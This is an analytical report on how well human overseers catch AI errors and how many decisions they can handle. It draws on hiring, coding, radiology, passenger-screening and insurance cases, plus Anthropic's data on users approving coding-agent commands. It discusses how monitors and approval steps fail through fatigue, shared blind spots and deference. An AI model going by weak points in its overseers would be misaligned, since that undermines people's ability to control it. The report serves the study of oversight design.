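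A judge can be right to depart from the tool, because the tool predicts risk and a judge has to weigh other things too. But that doesn't explain why defendants with the same score should fare differently by race.

Green argues that ineffective oversight is itself harmful because it makes a flawed algorithm look safe and shifts blame from the managers who chose the algorithm to the frontline worker who failed to correct it. Green therefore wants agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

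The general conclusion that people can't do the job goes somewhat further than the evidence. Green drew on other researchers' studies, most of which predate chatbots and AI agents, and mentions an exception. Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that screens reports of neglect and abuse. Later experiments allow a more precise look at when people fail.

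### Recruiters who knew that the AI could discriminate

The experiment closest to the recruitment firm's situation is the Joint Research Centre study that the EDPS summarised. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* gives the full account. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, and each chose between two applicants 12 times.

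The applicants were real people who had already done a task. "Job" applicants had added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes, and "loan" applicants had decided how much of the loan to pay back. The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and earned more if the person they chose had done well.

One group decided without AI, another used a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third used a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the third group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate, and told the users of the fair AI that relying on it would not.

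Participants followed the fair AI and the generic AI to the same extent. Without AI, participants favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led participants to discriminate against Italians, while the fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet the participants often went against the AI's advice. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following either AI throughout, so they were rejecting a lot of useful advice. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. This leaves an employer with two problems, because the advice tilted the group's choices towards discrimination while individuals failed to benefit from much of its accuracy.

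The result is less surprising given that the generic hiring model was right 91% of the time, and the fair one 85%, on the data the researchers used to build and validate them. Participants whose pay depended on picking strong performers had a reason to follow the generic model despite the warning. The firm's overseers have a similar reason if clients pay for successful placements.

Thirteen participants also joined interviews and workshops, where they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) addresses both requests and recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

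### Confident and wrong

Detection is easier to measure when everyone can agree on what an error is, as with computer code. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python to complete six small tasks with a coding agent. The agent wrote correct code in two tasks. In two others it made an error that an automatic check flagged, and in the remaining two it made a silent defect, an error that the check missed.

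One task was to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which there was a usable result, a detection rate of 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the solution at four or five out of five. They were nearly as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed one, so a manager would learn very little from asking an overseer how sure she is. Asking how thoroughly she checked might be slightly more useful. Participants rated their thoroughness at 4.14 out of five on average when they had caught the defect and 3.49 when they had missed it.

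The failures did not come from a lack of effort, since in 65 of the 71 cases the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check. But in only 40 cases did they examine a risk connected with the task's requirements. In 35 of those, they produced evidence that exposed the defect, though in five of the 35 they did not recognise what it meant. They recognised it in the other 30 and fixed the code in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

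An overseer at the firm could fail in the same way. She might open the forklift driver's CV, read only the first page, look up his last employer and accept the rank, missing the licence on page two. The log would still show that she had opened the CV.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on average on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of that difference is the time they spent repairing the defects they found. The tasks were short exercises with planted errors, and one participant admitted to checking less because little seemed to be at stake. That is a limitation of the study, although an overseer reviewing her 250th CV of the day may also feel that little is at stake.

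### Does expertise help?

Article 26(2) requires competent overseers, and the experiments mostly support that requirement. In the coding study, beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This gives the firm another reason to choose overseers for their knowledge of recruitment rather than of AI tools.

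*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment that bears on how far expertise protects people from an AI system's errors. Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

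| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the novices, but they still got more than half of those images wrong. The setting was artificial. No real system had produced the suggestions, and an error rate of 12 in 40 is high for a product that a hospital would buy. Rarer errors might be harder to catch, since readers would have less reason to watch for them.

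Other research has found experts more resilient to AI errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an August 2026 study of nearly 800 people who used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. Primary care physicians stayed about as accurate when the AI gave bad advice, while medical students deferred to it more. But in a simulated study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises, incorrect advice left participants less accurate than they were with no advice. Correct advice made an accurate decision much more likely.

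These differences are hard to reconcile because the tasks and the ways of presenting the advice varied. Experts do seem to resist bad advice better than novices. But an employer can't infer from this that its own experts will catch most errors, and would have to test them on its own system.

### Training and feedback

The best recent test of trained people is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions.

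Doctors given error-free AI suggestions averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose suggestions included errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Only half of the second group's cases contained an error, so the loss on those cases would be about 28 points if both groups did equally well on the rest. Use of the AI was optional, and about 70% of participants used it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

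Twenty hours of training is probably more than most firms would give a recruiter who uses a ranking tool. The trial doesn't show that the training was useless, because it had no comparison group of untrained doctors, who might have done even worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites other work suggesting that doctors benefit more from AI after training in AI literacy. Both findings could be right, since training might help people use good advice without making them much better at spotting bad advice.

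Feedback on people's own mistakes looks more promising than general instruction. After the first three coding tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had done. Participants fixed 10 of 36 silent defects before this feedback and 18 of 35 after it. They aimed their checks better and were better at recognising what the results meant, though they didn't check more often.

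Some of this improvement may come from practice. Suspicion probably also played a part, since one participant said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap. But suspicion is useful in an overseer, and the planted errors that the EDPS and AESIA recommend are partly meant to produce it.

Alertness after a flagged error may not last long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after an error the automatic check had flagged, but only one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only six people. If alertness does fade that fast, planting an error every few months would do little, and the firm would have to mix planted errors into the ordinary work every day.

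### Do explanations help?

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly, and providers often try to achieve this with explanations. Green warned that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong advice. In the skin study, according to Columbia DBMI, explanations raised the accuracy of people without medical training by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong.

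On those figures, an explanation improves average accuracy if the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. That might justify explanations in a tool for the general public. But an overseer is there specifically to catch the AI's errors, and the explanations reduced accuracy when the AI was wrong.

The format of the AI's output also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each. Some worked without AI, while the others saw output from GPT-4, which newer models have long surpassed, in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI. The other two formats did not improve accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

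| What the radiologists saw | Followed the AI when it was right | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five possible diagnoses, each with a short reason | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

(The ranges depend on whether the explanation was itself correct.)

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors notice the AI's errors, but their results clearly support this only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Compared with a bare diagnosis, step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to how often radiologists followed wrong advice. They followed right advice somewhat more often, but the AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step, in 80% of cases instead of 75%. Among cases in which the AI was either right in every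 format or wrong in every format, the advantage of step-by-step reasoning was no longer significant.

The radiologists in the trial also rejected more of the AI's errors than they corrected. With step-by-step reasoning, the AI was right in 16 of the 20 cases, and the radiologists wrongly departed from its diagnosis in 6% to 9% of those, or one to one and a half cases each. They rejected about 70% of its wrong diagnoses, or nearly three of the four. The AI alone was still more accurate than any group of radiologists, so they can't have corrected more of its diagnoses than they wrongly changed. That means at most about half of their replacements for the wrong diagnoses can have been correct.

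Explanations are probably most useful when they give the overseer something to check, such as a missing forklift licence. A vague explanation such as "limited relevant experience" leaves the overseer little to do but agree or disagree. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reviews literature that supports this indirectly, finding that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

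### Warnings, and who looks first

The AI Act addresses automation bias mainly by making overseers aware of it, but the evidence that awareness reduces it is poor. The recruiters and lenders in the Joint Research Centre's experiment knew that the generic AI could lead them to discriminate, but they followed it as readily as others followed the fair one. The programmers knew that the automatic check covered only basic functions, but one said they had "assumed the solution was correct" once it passed the check. Green cites older research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

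The two recent experiments did not compare people who were warned with people who were not, so a warning may still help a little. But it can't prevent every error, because not all errors come from automation bias. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) cites a study of 40 clinicians reading knee scans, in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with an AI's help.

Changing the order of work has better support. In the skin study, people, including physicians, deferred more to the AI's recommendation when they saw it before forming their own view. The firm could hide the rank until the overseer has read the application, as the Dutch data protection authority suggests.

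There is some evidence against this. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but hardly helped once the doctors had formed a hypothesis. The two findings are consistent if people give less weight to late advice, whether it is good or bad. A hospital that wants the highest number of correct diagnoses from a very accurate AI may therefore prefer to show its suggestion first. But an overseer's job is to catch the AI's errors, so it is worth losing some good advice to catch more of them, at least for decisions that the firm can't easily reverse.

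### When people improve on the system

People sometimes improve on AI. The programmers fixed 28 defects that would otherwise have remained in the code. The child welfare staff in Allegheny County caught many of the tool's errors, and the experienced physicians in the skin study mostly resisted bad advice.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial that had the opposite result. Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The doctors gained almost nothing from using the model, even though it scored 16 percentage points higher on its own than the doctors who worked without it.

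One plausible explanation is that people add most when they have, or can get, information that the system lacks. A programmer can test a refund, and a child welfare worker may hear something in a phone call that isn't in any database. The doctors had the same written case as the model, so they could contribute only their judgement. If this is right, experiments with written cases underestimate what an overseer could do with the original CV and permission to phone the applicant, though they may be accurate for an overseer who sees only the ranker's summary.

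### Would a second reviewer catch the rest?

If one reviewer misses too many errors, the obvious remedy is to add a second. The AI Act's two-person rule for remote biometric identification is based on the same idea. If each reviewer misses 30% of errors and their misses are independent, 9% of errors will get past both (0.3 × 0.3). Of the firm's 60 wrong ranks a day, one reviewer would miss 18 and two would miss about five.

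Two reviewers are independent if the second is no more likely to miss an error when the first has missed it. This is rarely true, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose half of the errors are hard, and each reviewer misses 10% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, or 30% overall. Together they miss 1% of the easy errors and 25% of the hard ones. That is 13% of all errors, compared with the 9% they would miss if they were independent.

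The differences were larger in the coding study, where participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task but only 8% in another. Two people working separately would both miss a defect of the refund kind about 6% of the time, and one of the harder kind about 85% of the time. If the two kinds were equally common, the pair would miss 45% of them. Squaring the average individual miss rate of 58.5% would give 34%, which is too low.

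A second reader is less of a safeguard when both readers see the same suggestion. In the mammogram experiment, the very experienced radiologists rated 17.7% of the images wrongly when the suggestion was right and 54.5% when it was wrong. If two such radiologists worked separately and their mistakes were otherwise independent, both would be wrong on about 3% of the images with a right suggestion and about 30% of those with a wrong one. They would both be wrong most often on the images where the hospital most needed a second opinion. If they chose the same wrong category, their agreement would look like confirmation.

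The second reviewer may also defer to the first. If she goes along with a rank half of the time because a colleague has accepted it, the pair misses 0.3 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 19.5% of errors, more than twice the figure for independent reviewers. The "half" is an assumption, since none of these experiments had two reviewers check the same case in turn. But people in the skin study deferred more to an answer they saw first, and a trusted colleague's answer could easily have the same effect. The first reviewer may also check less carefully if she knows someone will check after her.

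A second AI isn't necessarily more independent. Dissanayake and colleagues point out that when a user asks the same agent to check its own code, the result looks like verification but involves no independent judgement. In Bauer's formal model, the likelihood that anyone can establish an AI's failure falls by half if the checker relies entirely on the same underlying AI model as the system and half of the AI's errors are common to both.

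The firm also has to decide what happens when two reviewers disagree. If either can change a rank alone, they catch more errors but also change more correct ranks to wrong ones. At the false override rate in the table at the start, two independent reviewers would wrongly change about 23 of the 285 correct ranks instead of 12. If both have to agree on a change, they wrongly change far fewer, but two people who each catch 70% of errors will then correct only 49%. Sending disagreements to a third person avoids some of these mistakes but takes more working time.

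The firm can make two checks more independent by hiding the rank and the first reviewer's decision from the second reviewer. It can also have one reviewer read individual CVs while the other checks the day's results by language, where a problem like the one with the Greek CVs would show up.

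## How many decisions can one person oversee?

Second reviewers, planted errors and hidden ranks all take time, and the recruitment firm's four overseers have a fixed amount of it. The number of overseers the firm needs depends on how many outputs the ranker produces, what share of them someone examines (the review rate), how long each review takes, and how much of the day an overseer can spend on reviews:

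Overseers needed = outputs per day × review rate × minutes per review ÷ working minutes per overseer

Suppose each of the four overseers can review applications for six hours a day, leaving two hours of an eight-hour day for breaks, training and conversations with colleagues. Together they have 24 hours, which gives them 72 seconds per application if they examine all 1,200. A recruiter can skim the first page of a CV in that time, but she will seldom reach the forklift licence on page two.

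Ten minutes is more realistic if she has to read the whole application, compare it with others and record a reason. Reviewing every application would then take 12,000 minutes a day, enough work for about 33 people. At that pace, the firm's four overseers can examine 144 applications a day, or 12%.

| Minutes per review | Overseers needed to examine all 1,200 | Applications that four overseers can examine |
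|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 4 | 1,200 (100%) |
| 3 | 10 | 480 (40%) |
| 5 | about 17 | 288 (24%) |
| 10 | about 33 | 144 (12%) |
| 20 | about 67 | 72 (6%) |

The middle column shows how many people must be at work on an average day. If holidays and illness keep each overseer away 15% of the time, the firm has to employ about 39 people to have 33 present. On a busy January Monday with 2,500 applications, full review at ten minutes each would take 69 people.

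By the same formula, the number of outputs one person can oversee in a day equals 360 divided by the product of the review rate and the minutes per review. An overseer who spends ten minutes on every application can oversee 36 a day. If she examines only 12% of them, she can oversee 300, which is her current daily share. That is not obviously too many, but nobody examines 264 of those applications.

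The easiest way to have one person oversee more decisions is to shorten each review, but some evidence suggests that this makes the reviews worse. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a theoretical paper on review capacity, cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion. They then search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A newly promoted examiner is presumably no less skilled than before, so lack of time is the likely cause.

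### When more review makes the list worse

Suppose 5% of the ranks, or 60 a day, are badly wrong, and the overseers correct 70% of the wrong ranks they examine. The 70% figure is generous, since programmers in the coding experiment fixed only 39% of the silent defects. A random sample of 144 applications would contain about seven of the 60 errors, and the overseers would correct about five.

Now suppose software first picks out the 144 applications whose ranks look least reliable, and 36 of the 60 errors are among them. The same four people, working at the same speed, would correct about 25 errors.

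If the firm hired enough people to examine every rank, they would correct 42 of the 60 wrong ranks. But at a false override rate of 5%, they would also change 57 of the 1,140 correct ranks to wrong ones, so the list would end the day with 75 errors instead of 60.

| What the overseers examine | Wrong ranks corrected | Right ranks spoiled | Wrong ranks at the end of the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
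| 144 at random | 5 | 7 | 62 |
| 144 that a filter selects | 25 | 5 | 40 |
| All 1,200 | 42 | 57 | 75 |

The rule that the detection rate must be more than 19 times the false override rate holds only when 5% of the ranks are wrong. For any error rate, review reduces the number of errors only if overseers correct a larger share of the outputs they examine than they spoil:

error rate × detection rate > share of correct outputs × false override rate

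The ranker gets 5% of ranks wrong, and overseers catch 70% of those errors, so they correct 3.5% of all ranks (5% × 70%). But they also wrongly override 5% of the correct ranks, which spoils 4.75% of all ranks (95% × 5%), so review does harm. Review breaks even when the error rate equals the false override rate divided by the sum of the detection rate and the false override rate, which here is 5 ÷ 75, or 6.7%. Overseers with these skills improve the list only if more than about one in 15 of the ranks they examine is wrong.

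This condition doesn't depend on the number of outputs or overseers, so hiring more people of the same ability can't fix the problem. A filter can, because it raises the error rate among the applications that people see. In the filtered pile, 36 of 144 ranks are wrong, or 25%. Even a mediocre filter would be enough, because the threshold is ten errors among the 144, and a random selection of that size would contain seven.

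Full review would still be worthwhile if the firm judged the benefit of correcting a wrong rank to be more than about 1.4 times the harm of making a right one wrong (57 ÷ 42). Before relying on that judgment, the firm should check what kind of mistakes its overseers make, because an overseer can also move a good applicant down.

The firm could instead have a second overseer confirm each change. Full review produces 99 changes a day, and at ten minutes each, confirming them would take 990 minutes of work, which needs fewer than three extra people. If the second overseer had the same skills and judged independently, they would confirm about 29 corrections and three mistakes, leaving about 33 wrong ranks instead of 75. In practice the two overseers would share some blind spots, so the gain would be smaller. But the second check would add little expense for a firm that already pays for full review,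 and a colleague at the next desk should discourage overrides less than a manager who answers the next day.

### Screening 177 million passengers with 100 people

The EU's air passenger screening uses software to filter bookings on a large scale before people review them. Airlines must send booking data to a national unit before a flight. Software compares the data with police databases and with patterns that suggest smuggling or terrorism. A person must review each match before the unit passes it on to the police or customs.

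According to the European Commission (2020), the software flagged 0.59% of passengers in 2019 and units passed on 0.11%. In 2018 the figures were 0.25% and 0.04%. The reviewers therefore discarded roughly four out of five matches. A typical false match is a passenger who shares a name with someone on a watch list.

In *Ligue des droits humains* (case C-817/19, 2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union said that at least five out of six matches were false in both 2018 and 2019. By the Commission's percentages, that is correct for 2018 but slightly too high for 2019. The Court found that so many false matches limit the system's suitability but do not destroy it. It said that suitability "essentially depends on the proper functioning of the subsequent verification" by people.

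The Court held that member states must give reviewers clear, objective criteria for that verification, so that two reviewers would treat the same match alike. The units must document each review, and reviewers must look for discriminatory results as well as false matches. If the reviewer and the software disagree, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's result.

The Court also ruled out self-learning software that changes its own criteria without human involvement. One reason was that it might be impossible to find out why such a program had produced a match, which could make the human review pointless. Unexplained results also increase the minutes per review in the staffing formula. If the recruitment firm's filter flags an application because "page two could not be read", an overseer can open page two and resolve the flag quickly, but if it shows only a risk score of 0.83,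 she has to read the whole application.

Germany publishes figures on both the number of cases and the staff of the unit that reviews them. *Verarbeitung von Fluggastdaten in Deutschland im Jahr 2025* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government's answer to a parliamentary question, reports that the software processed data on 176.9 million passengers in 2025, counting frequent flyers more than once. It produced 247,042 cases for review. Staff reviewed all of them and passed on 100,406, or 41%. The unit had 100 posts, all filled.

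That makes about 2,470 cases per post in a year. If each person worked 220 days of 360 minutes, they would have had 11 cases a day and 32 minutes for each. The actual time per case must be lower, because the unit also received 7,120 requests to search its stored data and some of the staff presumably manage the others. It is still far more time than the firm's overseers have. Without the filter, looking at every passenger for one minute would have taken more than 2,200 people.

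But the number of cases per person is rising. A year earlier, the unit had 93 posts for 214,240 cases, according to the Bundesregierung's *Sachstand und Gesetzgebungsvorhaben zur Fluggastdatenspeicherung in Deutschland* (2025). Between 2024 and 2025, cases rose by 15%, in line with passenger numbers, while posts rose by less than 8%. If both kept growing at those rates for five years, each person would have about 40% more cases.

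Review at this second stage easily passes the break-even test, because most of the matches are false. Suppose 80 out of 100 matches are false, and a rather poor reviewer recognises half of them but wrongly dismisses a fifth of the true ones. The reviewer spares 40 innocent passengers a police check and lets through four people the police wanted to see. That greatly reduces the number of errors, though one of the four could be dangerous enough to outweigh the improvement.

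Reviewers can't correct what a filter misses, because they never see it. In Germany, more than 99.8% of passengers received no human review, and the Court acknowledged that the software may overlook people it should flag. Reviewers also don't always learn whether they were right about the cases they do see. In 2025, the German unit passed on 76,204 cases that concerned wanted objects rather than wanted people, and the government has no analysis of what came of them.

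The Commission presented its percentages as proof that the screening is well targeted. The EDPB was less convinced, noting that the Commission had only a few success stories to set against mass data processing. The reviewers could have done good work on either view, but a low rate of false matches after review doesn't show that the screening was worth doing.

ETIAS, the EU's travel authorisation system for visitors who don't need a visa, has a similar design. Under its 2018 regulation, an applicant whose data produce no match gets an authorisation automatically. Otherwise, a central unit checks whether the match really concerns the applicant. If it does, staff in a member state decide the case, normally within 96 hours of the application. No figures on their workload seem to be public yet, but the formula shows how much it depends on the share of applications that need a manual decision.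 If each decision takes 30 minutes, a million applications a year keep about four people busy when 1% need one, and 19 when 5% do. A small loosening of the matching rules can therefore overwhelm a unit whose staff and deadline stay the same.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly signed off large numbers of refusals without looking at the cases. Cigna handles some payment requests through a process called PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis). The news organisation ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests this way in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*. One medical director allegedly rejected 60,000 in one month, according to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023).

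Doctors would need 100 hours to refuse 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each, and 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. The director's 60,000 refusals would have taken 20 hours at the faster rate. Even a 160-hour working month spent on nothing else would have allowed less than ten seconds for each. If the figures are right, telling the doctors to be more careful would have made no difference, because whoever decided how many claims each doctor received had already determined how closely each claim could be checked.

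In court, Cigna called ProPublica's report "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) also denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm".

Overseeing a rule instead of individual cases can be sensible. If a test is never useful for a particular diagnosis, a doctor can decide once to refuse all such claims, and reading a thousand identical ones adds little. But a patient's file may contain a reason to make an exception, and no doctor will find it in 1.2 seconds. The plaintiffs also say that Cigna promised in its policies that a medical director would make the decision. An organisation that oversees only the rule should tell people so, and not present a signature on each case as a review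 of it.

The courts haven't decided who is right. At the end of March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed part of the case to proceed. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that he dismissed the plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits but let them amend those claims. Courthouse News reports that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs whose cases, according to Cigna, never went through PxDx. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the plaintiffs still describe the practice as refusing thousands of claims "en masse without meaningful medical review".

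By August 2026 Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides then asked for slightly later deadlines in the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Under the proposed schedule, they would argue until March 2027 about whether the case can go ahead as a class action. The trial date is 30 November 2027, and a similar case is under way in Connecticut.

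### Approving an AI agent's requests

An AI agent that asks permission for every step can require a similarly large number of decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Coding agents are not usually high-risk AI systems, but a user who approves each step is a human in the loop.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually have run if approved. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The company's automatic check, which reviews the agent's commands in place of the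 user, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

The automatic check let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those. Having a person review everything the software approved would have caused an enormous number of interruptions and raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89% to 89.6%.

These are the company's own data, and it published them to support a change to its product. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer with a real database. The results also don't include how often the testers or the automatic check blocked a harmless command, and nobody can apply the break-even condition without these false override rates. Still, the difference between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these objections to explain entirely.

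The testers also did worse in longer sessions, stopping about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* had already described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Fatigue may not explain all of the decline, since testers who got through 50 requests may have been fast clickers from the start. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) found that sending reviewers more cases can lower safety, based on a simulation with an assumed rate of fatigue.

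Anthropic's users reject 39% of the plans that its AI agent, Claude, presents for approval, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Part of the difference may be a matter of taste, since people can disagree with a plan for many reasons but rarely have reason to forbid a routine command. Still, the difference suggests that people give more thought to a few substantial decisions than to many small ones.

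This is another reason for the recruitment firm to control most of an agent's 9,600 daily steps with rules set in advance and keep its overseers' time for rejections. Systems with several agents will make this more pressing. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists as a possible failure "oversight that saturates faster than humans can intervene".

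Anthropic has since made the automatic check the default for most users, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. A deployer of a high-risk AI system could not make such a check the default, because its overseers have to be people, but it can use one to choose which decisions they review.

### What should four overseers do with 1,440 minutes?

Given the figures above, the firm's overseers should spend most of their time on applications that a filter selects. The filter might select CVs that have unreadable pages, are in a language the provider hasn't tested the ranker on, score just below the cut-off, or are ranked with low confidence. The firm needs to check that the filter doesn't discriminate. If it flagged foreign names, for instance, applicants with those names would wait longer for an answer, and overseers would make more false overrides in their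 cases.

If the filter can sort applications by how likely the rank is to be wrong, the firm can also use the break-even condition to decide when the overseer should stop. With a detection rate of 70% and a false override rate of 5%, she should stop when the next application has less than a 6.7% chance of being wrongly ranked, because after that she is more likely to change a correct rank than to fix a wrong one.

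The filter won't flag errors that leave no trace, such as the missed forklift licence. The firm can find these only by checking some of the applications the filter did not select.

This is what random samples are good for. They correct few errors, but they show how many there are. The firm can't simply count overrides, however, because the count includes overseers' mistakes. At the rates above, overseers would change 8.25% of a random sample, although only 5% of the ranks are wrong. If the firm knows the detection rate and the false override rate from tests with planted cases, it can work backwards:

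Error rate = (share changed − false override rate) ÷ (detection rate − false override rate)

With the firm's figures, that is (8.25% − 5%) ÷ (70% − 5%) = 5%. A manager who treated the 8.25% override rate as the ranker's error rate would overestimate the error rate by about two-thirds.

Monitoring the overall results takes even less time. An hour of it each day replaces six reviews of filtered applications, which would have corrected about one error. If the monitoring reveals once a year that the ranker is misreading Greek CVs, and this had been causing 40 errors a day, fixing the problem prevents as many errors in about seven working days as the skipped reviews would have corrected in a year. But charts don't help with one-off errors, and a pattern takes longer to show up in a small group. If only two or three Greek CVs arrive each day, a week of low ranks could be chance.

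One reasonable way to divide the 1,440 minutes is to spend 1,140 on 114 flagged applications, 240 on 24 chosen at random from the rest, and 60 on the overall results. The overseers would correct about 20 errors a day instead of 25, but they would also examine 480 unflagged applications in a month of 20 working days. About 14 of those would have wrong ranks if the filter works as assumed. Finding many more would mean that the filter misses too many errors.

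This still leaves more than 1,000 applicants a day whom nobody examines individually. If the firm sends their rejections automatically, it has a problem under Article 22 of the GDPR that no filter can solve, however few errors remain.

### More people or fewer applications

Once a filter is in place, extra overseers help less than the staffing formula suggests. Each of the first four examines 36 flagged applications a day, corrects about six errors and makes one or two correct ranks wrong. A fifth would have to work on the 1,056 applications the filter did not flag, only 2.3% of which are ranked wrongly. She would make the list worse overall, because she would correct about one error every two days and make nearly two correct ranks wrong every day.

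A real filter wouldn't divide the applications so neatly, so the returns would fall more gradually. Even so, the firm should probably use new staff to give each flagged application more time. If eight overseers spent 20 minutes on each of the 144, and this raised the detection rate to 85% and cut the false override rate to 2%, they would correct 31 errors and wrongly change two correct ranks. Those rates are guesses, but the firm could test them with planted errors before hiring anyone.

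More accurate overseers would also change the case for full review. With a false override rate of 1% instead of 5%, examining all 1,200 applications would remove a net total of about 31 errors a day, compared with 24 from examining only the filtered 144. The firm would need 29 more people to remove those seven extra errors. The main benefit of adding them would be that every applicant got a real human decision, which may be worth paying for but is separate from accuracy.

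Hiring more reviewers is also only a temporary fix if the number of applications keeps growing by a percentage each year. Naito's condition for real review is that volume times the time per item must not exceed the reviewers' available time. If volume grows 30% a year, doubling the staff adds 2.6 years before the workload exceeds that limit. The time per item can grow too. If each year the firm received 20% more applications and each took 10% longer to read, the workload would rise by 32% a year.

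Such growth is plausible now that people can have AI write their applications. Naito cites the Japan Patent Office, which received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as the month before. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. Naito argues that institutions should therefore slow the growth itself by limiting what they take in. In 2026 arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, limited each person to two submissions a month.

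Naito's model uses assumed values, and even with those, the proposed limits gain a median of only three years more than extra reviewers and better tools would. A limit on applications per person also doesn't stop the number of applicants from growing, and an applicant with an AI agent could register under several names. The principle is still sound, because a limit that only counts applications requires no judgement about their content. The firm therefore doesn't need a second AI system to enforce it, or more overseers to check that system.

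Delaying decisions helps only with temporary backlogs. If the firm holds rejections until an overseer has examined them, it can catch up on a busy Monday's work by Friday. But if four overseers examine 144 of 1,200 applications a day, the queue grows by 1,056 every day. For four overseers to give every applicant a ten-minute review, the firm would have to cut its intake by 88%, which few clients would accept.

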